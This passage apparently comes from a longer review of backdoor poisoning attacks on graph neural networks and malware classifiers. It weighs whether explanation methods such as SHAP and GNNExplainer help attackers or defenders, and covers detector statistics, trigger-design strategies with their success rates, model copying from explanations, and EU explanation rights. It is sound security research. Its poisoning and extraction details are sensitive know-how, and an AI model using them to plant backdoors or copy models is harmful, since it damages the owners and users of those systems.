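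Against an attack that Downer and colleagues designed to evade their detector, the seven metrics with two votes averaged an F1 of 0.723, and XGBD averaged 0.392.

### How common backdoored graphs were in the tests

An F1 score means little without knowing how many of the tested graphs were backdoored. A detector that flags every graph has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share $\pi$ of graphs that are backdoored, so its score is

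$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

If 5% of graphs are backdoored, this is about 0.10. If half are, it is 0.67.

Downer and colleagues do not state this share, but their accuracy figures allow an estimate. When the rule requires all seven votes, the F1 for random triggers drops to 0.029, so the detector flags almost nothing, and its accuracy roughly equals the share of clean graphs. That accuracy was 0.532, which suggests that about 47% of the tested graphs were backdoored. The same calculation for the other attacks gives the following estimates.

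| Attack | F1 with two votes | Accuracy with two votes | Estimated share backdoored | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.786 | 0.801 | 47% | 0.64 |
| Least-important | 0.797 | 0.771 | 48% | 0.65 |
| Motif-Backdoor | 0.707 | 0.703 | 58% | 0.73 |
| TRAP | 0.790 | 0.731 | 56% | 0.72 |
| Clean-label | 0.779 | 0.566 | 87% | 0.93 |
| Designed to evade | 0.723 | 0.756 | 45% | 0.62 |

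TRAP is an attack that uses gradients to design different edge changes for each graph. The last two columns are inferred from averages over many attacks, so they are approximate. They also conflict with the published description of one set of example graphs, according to which 20% of the training graphs were backdoored and the rest were clean.

Two other results support the estimates. When the attacker poisoned 10% of the training graphs instead of 20%, the F1 for least-important triggers fell only from 0.80 to 0.76. It should have fallen much further if the share of backdoored graphs in the test had also halved. When Downer and colleagues lowered each threshold to the clean median, the best F1 for clean-label attacks was 0.933, almost exactly the F1 that flagging everything would give.

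The two-vote detector seems to do worse than a rule that flags every graph against the clean-label attack and Motif-Backdoor. It beats that rule by about 0.15 on random and least-important triggers, a much smaller margin than you would expect from a score near 0.8. XGBD averages 0.608 on random triggers, slightly below the score for flagging every graph, and 0.741 on least-important triggers, which is above that score.

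The accuracy figures also complicate the comparison between the two placements. With two votes, F1 is slightly higher for least-important triggers (0.797 against 0.786), but accuracy is higher for random ones (0.801 against 0.771). Both can be true if the detector finds more of the least-important triggers and also raises more false alarms. Solving for the rates that would produce the averages gives roughly these figures:

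| Placement | Backdoored graphs flagged | Clean graphs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78% | 18% |
| Least-important | 93% | 38% |

If only a fifth of the graphs were backdoored, as in the poisoned training sets, these rates would give an F1 of 0.62 for random triggers and 0.54 for least-important ones. Flagging every graph would give 0.33. The evidence therefore does not show that least-important placement makes a trigger easier to find. Most such triggers remain detectable, but many clean graphs would be discarded along with them. In a training set of 1,600 graphs with 320 backdoored, the detector would find about 300 of the backdoored graphs but also flag nearly 500 clean ones.

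### Triggers that hide better and work less well

Some triggers remain unimportant after training, but these tend to fail. Zhang, Ma and Dai measured this for clean-label attacks, which leave the labels correct. The first column of figures gives the share of trigger nodes among the three most important nodes around a poisoned node on Cora. The second gives the attack success rate on Pubmed with 100 poisoned nodes. ERBA is Xu and Picek's clean-label attack with random triggers.

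| Attack | Trigger share of top three (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERBA | 12.3 | 22.2 |
| GTA | 21.0 | 38.4 |
| DPGBA | 33.8 | 64.2 |
| UGBA | 42.4 | 71.1 |

The attacks rank in the same order in both columns. Four attacks are a small sample, and the columns come from different datasets, but success rates on Cora also follow this order. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes on Pubmed raised no success rate by more than one point, so the weaker attacks' lower success was not just due to having too few examples. BA-Logic, which trains its triggers to be important, succeeds far more often than any of the four.

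PRAETORIAN's hardest tests, with single-node triggers and correct labels, show a similar trade-off. The results on Cora with ten poisoned nodes were as follows, in per cent.

| Attack | Success rate without a defence | Trigger nodes found | Success rate with PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA and UGBA combined | 21.6 | 18 | 13.9 |
| DPGBA | 53.7 | 26 | 18.1 |
| UGBA | 92.2 | 84 | 6.8 |

The strongest attack was by far the easiest to find, and the best-hidden one rarely worked even without a defence. An attacker could try to make up for a weak trigger by poisoning more nodes, but this also made the triggers easier to find. With 160 poisoned nodes, PRAETORIAN found at least 87% of the trigger nodes in all three attacks and reduced each attack's success rate to below 1%.

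One method did achieve a high success rate while being hard to detect. Yang, Tang and colleagues added random noise to the features of multi-node triggers, which makes the trigger nodes harder to predict from one another. They also spread the triggers over many poisoned nodes so that no single node had much influence. Some versions on Cora still succeeded more than 80% of the time after the defence. These versions required many noisy extra nodes, which a defender might notice by other means, and in most cases they also reduced clean accuracy. The attack starts from Zhang and colleagues' random subgraphs and does not use importance scores to place them.

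## Why explanations serve both sides, and whether keeping them private would protect a model

An importance score estimates how a network's output responds to one part of its input. Both people checking an output and people trying to change it need this estimate. In the toy molecule, deleting the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds lowers the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.94 to 0.12. A chemist auditing the network can conclude that it relies on the nitro group. Someone who wants a mutagen to pass as harmless can use the same figures to decide which bonds to alter.

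For a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, the output $f$ is approximately

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)^{\top}\delta$$

An attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that moves the output in the desired direction. An auditor examines an input that someone may have altered to find which parts moved the output. Both need the gradient $\nabla f$, so a more accurate explainer could help both.

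In a backdoor attack, the attacker and defender usually explain different networks, and poisoning changes which parts of the input matter. An explanation can therefore help the attacker plan a trigger, but the attacker can't tell from it how visible the trigger will be after training.

### The same idea in malware detection

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) used an explainer to design triggers a year before Xu and colleagues' graph attack. The classifiers it attacked judge a program from a list of its features, such as its size or the number of web addresses it contains. Security companies train these classifiers partly on files that anyone can submit to public feeds, and existing antivirus engines label them. An attacker can submit harmless programs that contain a trigger but cannot choose their labels, so the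 attack has to be clean-label. The attacker later puts the same trigger into malware.

The explainer was SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides a classifier's output among the features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\phi_0+\sum_j\phi_j$$

Here $p$ is the probability of malware, $\phi_0$ is a baseline and $\phi_j$ is the contribution of feature $j$. A negative contribution pushes the program towards "harmless". Two of the three strategies choose the features with the largest total absolute contributions and then pick a value for each one separately. MinPopulation takes the rarest value in the data. CountAbsSHAP takes the value $v$ that minimises

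$$\frac{1}{c_v}+\sum|\phi_v|$$

where $c_v$ is the number of times the value occurs and the sum runs over those occurrences. The formula is meant to balance popularity against a weak link to either class. But if each occurrence contributes $s$ on average, the expression becomes $1/c_v+s\,c_v$, which is smallest at $c_v=1/\sqrt{s}$. For $s=0.001$, this is about 32 occurrences among hundreds of thousands of programs, so the formula still favours rare values.

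The Combined strategy is meant to blend in by using a combination of values that occurs in real programs. It picks the feature that points most strongly towards "harmless", gives it a common value that also points that way, discards every program without that value, and repeats the process on the remaining programs.

Severi and colleagues tested the strategies on EMBER, a collection of Windows programs with 600,000 labelled training examples and 2,351 features. They poisoned 6,000 examples, or 1%. They attacked a LightGBM classifier made of 100 decision trees and a four-layer neural network. The table shows the percentage of previously recognised malware that the backdoored classifier classified as harmless once the trigger was added to the malware.

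| Strategy | LightGBM, 8 features | LightGBM, 16 features | Neural network, 16 features | Neural network, 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountAbsSHAP | 97.2 | 100.0 | 63.2 | 79.6 |
| MinPopulation | 85.1 | 99.8 | 66.5 | 87.9 |
| Combined | 76.3 | 99.9 | 88.9 | 94.9 |

Clean accuracy barely changed. However, these attackers could set any feature to any value found in harmless programs, and most features are hard to control in a working file. When the researchers restricted the trigger to 17 features that their software could edit, the success rate against LightGBM fell to 44% for CountAbsSHAP, 41% for MinPopulation and 17% for Combined. They also tried to edit 100 harmless programs and 100 pieces of malware. They could add the LightGBM trigger to 75 of the harmless programs, which all stayed harmless, and to 47 pieces of malware, which still behaved maliciously.

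Feature importance also helped the defender in the same experiments. Isolation Forest, an algorithm that flags examples that are easy to separate from the rest, found only about 1% of the poisoned programs when run on every feature. When run on only the 32 most important features, it found all 6,000 for both CountAbsSHAP and MinPopulation, but only 204 of the 6,000 for Combined against LightGBM.

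#### Triggers chosen without an explainer

All three strategies use SHAP to choose features, so they do not show whether an attacker needs SHAP. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, chose triggers from the data alone. They looked for features whose values nearly all fall in one range, divided the possible values into five ranges, and took the rarest value from the emptiest range. They argue that a classifier can easily learn a trigger in such a range because few ordinary programs there contradict it.

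They compared this method with Severi and colleagues' strategies on an EMBER neural network, using eight features and only 30 poisoned programs. The poisoned programs were harmless ones, chosen either because they were the most similar to the malware or because the classifier found them atypical of their class. Each figure is the percentage of triggered malware that passed as harmless.

| Trigger | No poisoning | 30 programs similar to malware | 30 untypical programs |
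|---|---|---|---|
| CountAbsSHAP | 0.0 | 45.4 | 93.0 |
| MinPopulation | 0.0 | 50.7 | 94.6 |
| Combined | 74.2 | 49.0 | 66.1 |
| Sparse values, no explainer | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The trigger chosen without explanations was the strongest in both poisoning experiments. The Combined trigger fooled a clean network 74% of the time, and adding 30 poisoned programs made it less effective, so much of its high success rate in the original experiments may come from imitating harmless programs rather than from a backdoor. Explanations may still help in some settings, because the sparse trigger had no clear advantage when Tian and colleagues designed it on a neural network and used it against LightGBM.

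A strong trigger can also be easy to find. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) used SHAP to choose a fixed set of features, then compared methods of choosing their values. The attacks poisoned 1% of the training data, using harmless programs similar to malware. On the 2018 version of EMBER, the MinPopulation method succeeded 98% of the time, but Isolation Forest found every poisoned program. The Combined method succeeded 87% of the time, and Isolation Forest found none. Setting each feature to its 95th percentile, which requires no explanation of the values, succeeded 94% of the time, and Isolation Forest found 6% of the poisoned programs. On data from 2024, the percentile method was again more effective than Combined (93% against 72%) but easier to detect (29% against 3%). These tests altered lists of features, not working programs.

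### Who gains more

Defenders can run explanation methods on the finished network, while most attackers must plan their attacks using a clean version or a surrogate. But attackers know the trigger, its size and the target class, all of which defenders have to infer. This is a serious handicap for methods such as XGBD and GCleaner, whose users must guess how large a trigger to look for.

Attackers also usually can't revise poisoned examples once a company has collected them, but the company can run a new explainer years later. An attacker can prepare by studying published defences, and GEAttack was designed with GNNExplainer in mind, but preparing for a defence that doesn't exist yet is much harder.

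Errors harm the defender more than the attacker. An attacker with a poor ranking may lose little, since in the 2021 graph experiments random placement was only about one point less effective on average than least-important placement. A defender who misses some poisoned examples may still end up with a backdoored network. In one of Severi and colleagues' tests, a clustering defence removed 3,825 of the 6,000 poisoned programs and about 102,000 harmless ones, roughly a third of the harmless total, but the attack's success rate fell only from 41% to 26%.

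Explanations seem to help defenders more than attackers with trigger placement, because attackers do almost as well by placing triggers at random, and explanation-based detectors still find many triggers. Explanations have so far helped attackers more with the design of clean-label triggers, as BA-Logic's lead over its rivals showed. But BA-Logic calculates the importance scores itself.

### Who needs the owner's explanations

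One proposed defence is to stop releasing explanations of a network's predictions. This would help only against attackers who get their explanations from the owner, and the published attacks assume other kinds of access.

| Attack | Network the attacker explains | Access to the owner's network |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2021 | Owner's clean network | Gradients for GNNExplainer, output probabilities for GraphLIME |
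| Xu, Abad and Picek, 2023 | Owner's clean network | Gradients |
| *Motif-Backdoor* | Surrogate | Confidence scores |
| BA-Logic | Surrogate | None |
| Severi and colleagues, query-only version | Owner's classifier | Outputs |
| Severi and colleagues, surrogate version | Surrogate | None, but the attacker knows which features it uses |

None of these attackers asks the owner for an explanation. Anyone can run an explainer on a network that is published for download, so its owner cannot keep explanations private. If the owner keeps the network private but answers queries, an attacker can still use an explainer that needs only outputs. Severi and colleagues did this with a slow version of SHAP, and their attack reached a 55% success rate using the 17 editable features.

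Keeping the outputs private too would not stop BA-Logic, which needs no access to the target network. Surrogate models also worked in attacks on malware classifiers. A trigger that Severi and colleagues designed on their neural network reduced LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware by about 82 percentage points. An attacker with only 20% of the training data but the same type of classifier did about four points worse than one with all of it.

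The attack was weaker when the attacker faced several restrictions at once. Using a surrogate model, 20% of the data and only the 17 editable features, the Combined trigger reduced accuracy on triggered malware by about 11% at a 1% poisoning rate and 40% at 4%. Limiting access can therefore weaken an attack, but explanations are only one of the things an owner could withhold.

The case for withholding explanations is strongest for a private network that returns one with every answer. An attacker could collect the node rankings that the 2021 attack needs from those explanations, without needing gradients, and could also use the explanations to build a better copy of the network.

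### Copying a network from its explanations

*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* presents EGSteal, an attack that trains a copy of a graph neural network on the original's answers. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) assumes that each answer contains a predicted class and an importance score for every node. The copy's weights $\theta'$ minimise

$$\sum_i\Bigl[\ell_{\text{pred}}\bigl(y_i,f_{\theta'}(G_i)\bigr)+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{align}}(E_i,E'_i)\Bigr]$$

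where $y_i$ is the original network's label for graph $G_i$, and $E_i$ and $E'_i$ are the importance scores from the original and the copy. The first loss makes the copy give the same label. The second compares nodes in pairs and penalises the copy when it ranks them in a different order. The attacker also creates extra training graphs by altering nodes that the original treats as unimportant, on the assumption that the label will stay the same. This requires no further queries.

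In the main experiments, the number of queries the attacker made was 12% of the size of each dataset, or about 520 molecules for Mutagenicity. The owner's explainer was Graph-CAM, which scores each node using its final vector and the weights linking that vector to the predicted class. The table compares EGSteal with GNNStealing, an earlier attack that uses no explanations. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of test graphs on which the copy and the original agree. The second is Kendall's rank correlation between their node scores, where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

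| Dataset | GNNStealing | EGSteal |
|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 80.4 / 18.6 | 87.8 / 42.4 |
| NCI109 | 76.7 / 14.9 | 86.0 / 35.6 |
| AIDS | 86.7 / 35.8 | 93.3 / 62.9 |
| Mutagenicity | 85.1 / 29.3 | 88.8 / 45.0 |

EGSteal improved the ranking of nodes much more than it improved the predictions. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 45% means that the copy orders about 72% of node pairs the same way as the original, compared with 65% for GNNStealing on Mutagenicity.

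How much explanations help an attacker also depends on which explanation method the owner uses. On NCI109, when the owner used Graph-CAM, EGSteal's copy agreed with the original 12 percentage points more often than a basic copy trained only on labels. When the owner used GNNExplainer, the difference was only three points. EGSteal's copy used Graph-CAM, so an attacker who adapted the method to GNNExplainer might do better. Copying was also harder when the query molecules differed from the training data. With AIDS compounds as queries to a network trained on NCI109, the rank correlation fell to 7%.

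Withholding explanations would not stop attackers from copying a model. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, built copies that agreed with the originals on 84% to 89% of inputs without using explanations. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, addressed how to recover a network's parameters from only the class labels it outputs. Explanations also put other kinds of models at risk. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, reconstructed classifiers made of decision trees from counterfactual explanations.

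#### Would a copy make a better surrogate?

The EGSteal results measure how closely a copy imitates the original, so we can only infer how useful the copy would be for planning a backdoor. A better ranking of nodes should help an attacker use the 2021 placement method on a private network, but that method had little advantage over random placement even when the attacker ranked the nodes with the owner's own network. A copy that gets a quarter of the pairs wrong is unlikely to give the attacker a larger advantage.

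BA-Logic has little to gain from a copy made by EGSteal, because its surrogate already works well against networks of several designs. The surrogate also needs to resemble the network that the victim *will* train on the poisoned data, whereas EGSteal imitates one that the victim has already trained. The two networks may be similar if the victim regularly retrains the same design on similar data.

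A surrogate could be more useful to an attacker who has graphs but no labels, since the predictions of the owner's model would supply the labels. Even then, the predictions alone are enough to train the surrogate, and the explanations would only improve it.

### What withholding would cost

Explanations also matter to the people affected by AI decisions. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions about credit, insurance, jobs or housing if they don't know the reasons for them.

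EU law gives some of these people a right to an explanation, under Article 86 of the AI Act (European Commission consolidated text, July 2026). The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output, the decision has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements (Article 86's first paragraph, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

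The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which may have bought it from a supplier. If the supplier provides no explanations, the deployer may be unable to describe the main elements accurately. The remaining paragraphs, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces from the EU's official journal, allow exceptions that follow from EU or national law and limit the article to cases where other EU law does not already provide the right. They do not list a supplier's concern about backdoors as an exception.

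However, Article 86 does not require an organisation to publish a score for every node. An applicant turned down by a bank needs the reasons for one decision, while the EGSteal attacker used hundreds of explained predictions. An organisation could therefore explain individual decisions but limit how many explanations each customer can collect. An attacker with many accounts could get around the limit. A short verbal explanation would also be less useful than node scores to someone who wants to check the network's reasoning in detail.

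Without gradients or importance scores, independent auditors would have to use slower methods that query the network repeatedly, and they could not run most of the published backdoor defences. The owner could share these privately with auditors under contract without making them public. The owner could also add random noise to the scores, but this would make them less reliable for auditors as well as for attackers.

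The right to an explanation is unlikely to expose many backdoors. If a trigger makes a fraudulent application look sound, the attacker receives the decision and has no reason to question it, so auditors and owners have to look for such cases themselves.

An owner with sensitive data might also withhold explanations to protect privacy, even if doing so had no effect on backdoors. Olatunji et al. (2023) study whether feature explanations leak the private connections in a network's training graph.

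### Control over the training data

Every attacker who poisons training data needs a way to add or alter examples. Controlling that access would block these attackers whether or not they used an explainer, and it would leave explanations available to auditors and customers.

In practice, companies cannot refuse outside data. Severi and colleagues note that commercial malware classifiers need tens or hundreds of millions of labelled programs, and that companies use public feeds because harmless software is so varied. A social network has to let new people join and make connections. Protecting the network's labels would not stop a clean-label attack such as Zhang, Ma and Dai's BA-Logic.

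Checking a sample of the data works only if the attacker poisons a lot of it. With 6,000 poisoned files among roughly 300,000 harmless ones, a random check of 1,000 would include about 20. With Tian and colleagues' 30 files, the chance that the check includes even one is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx0.10$$

and the inspector would still have to recognise it. Limits on each contributor have a similar weakness. If no account could supply more than 100 files, an attacker would need 60 accounts to submit 6,000, but only one to submit 30.

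Controls on training data are more relevant than secrecy about explanations, because they restrict access that the attacker needs. A company could first train a classifier on files from known software publishers, then compare it with one trained on all its files. Someone who downloads a trained network has to rely on the checks made by whoever released it.

### Evidence from deployed systems

The evidence for these attacks comes from researchers' own experiments. The papers on graph neural networks by Xu, Abad and Picek and by Zhang, Ma and Dai support their assumptions with hypothetical examples, and neither documents an attack on a deployed network.

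Severi and colleagues came closer to real conditions by producing working files and running them in a sandbox. They also scanned the files with two commercial antivirus products, which did not change the labels of the harmless programs. But they poisoned only classifiers they had trained themselves on public data, and did not try to get poisoned files into a company's training set. The earlier demonstration they cite against a commercial malware classifier altered malware to avoid detection and did not involve a backdoor.

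The lack of a documented case in these papers is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a successful backdoor barely changes ordinary performance. It does mean that the success rates reported here don't estimate how often a real attacker would succeed. A real attacker would also have to get the poisoned examples through the company's data collection, and the examples would have to stay in the training set until the company next trained its network.
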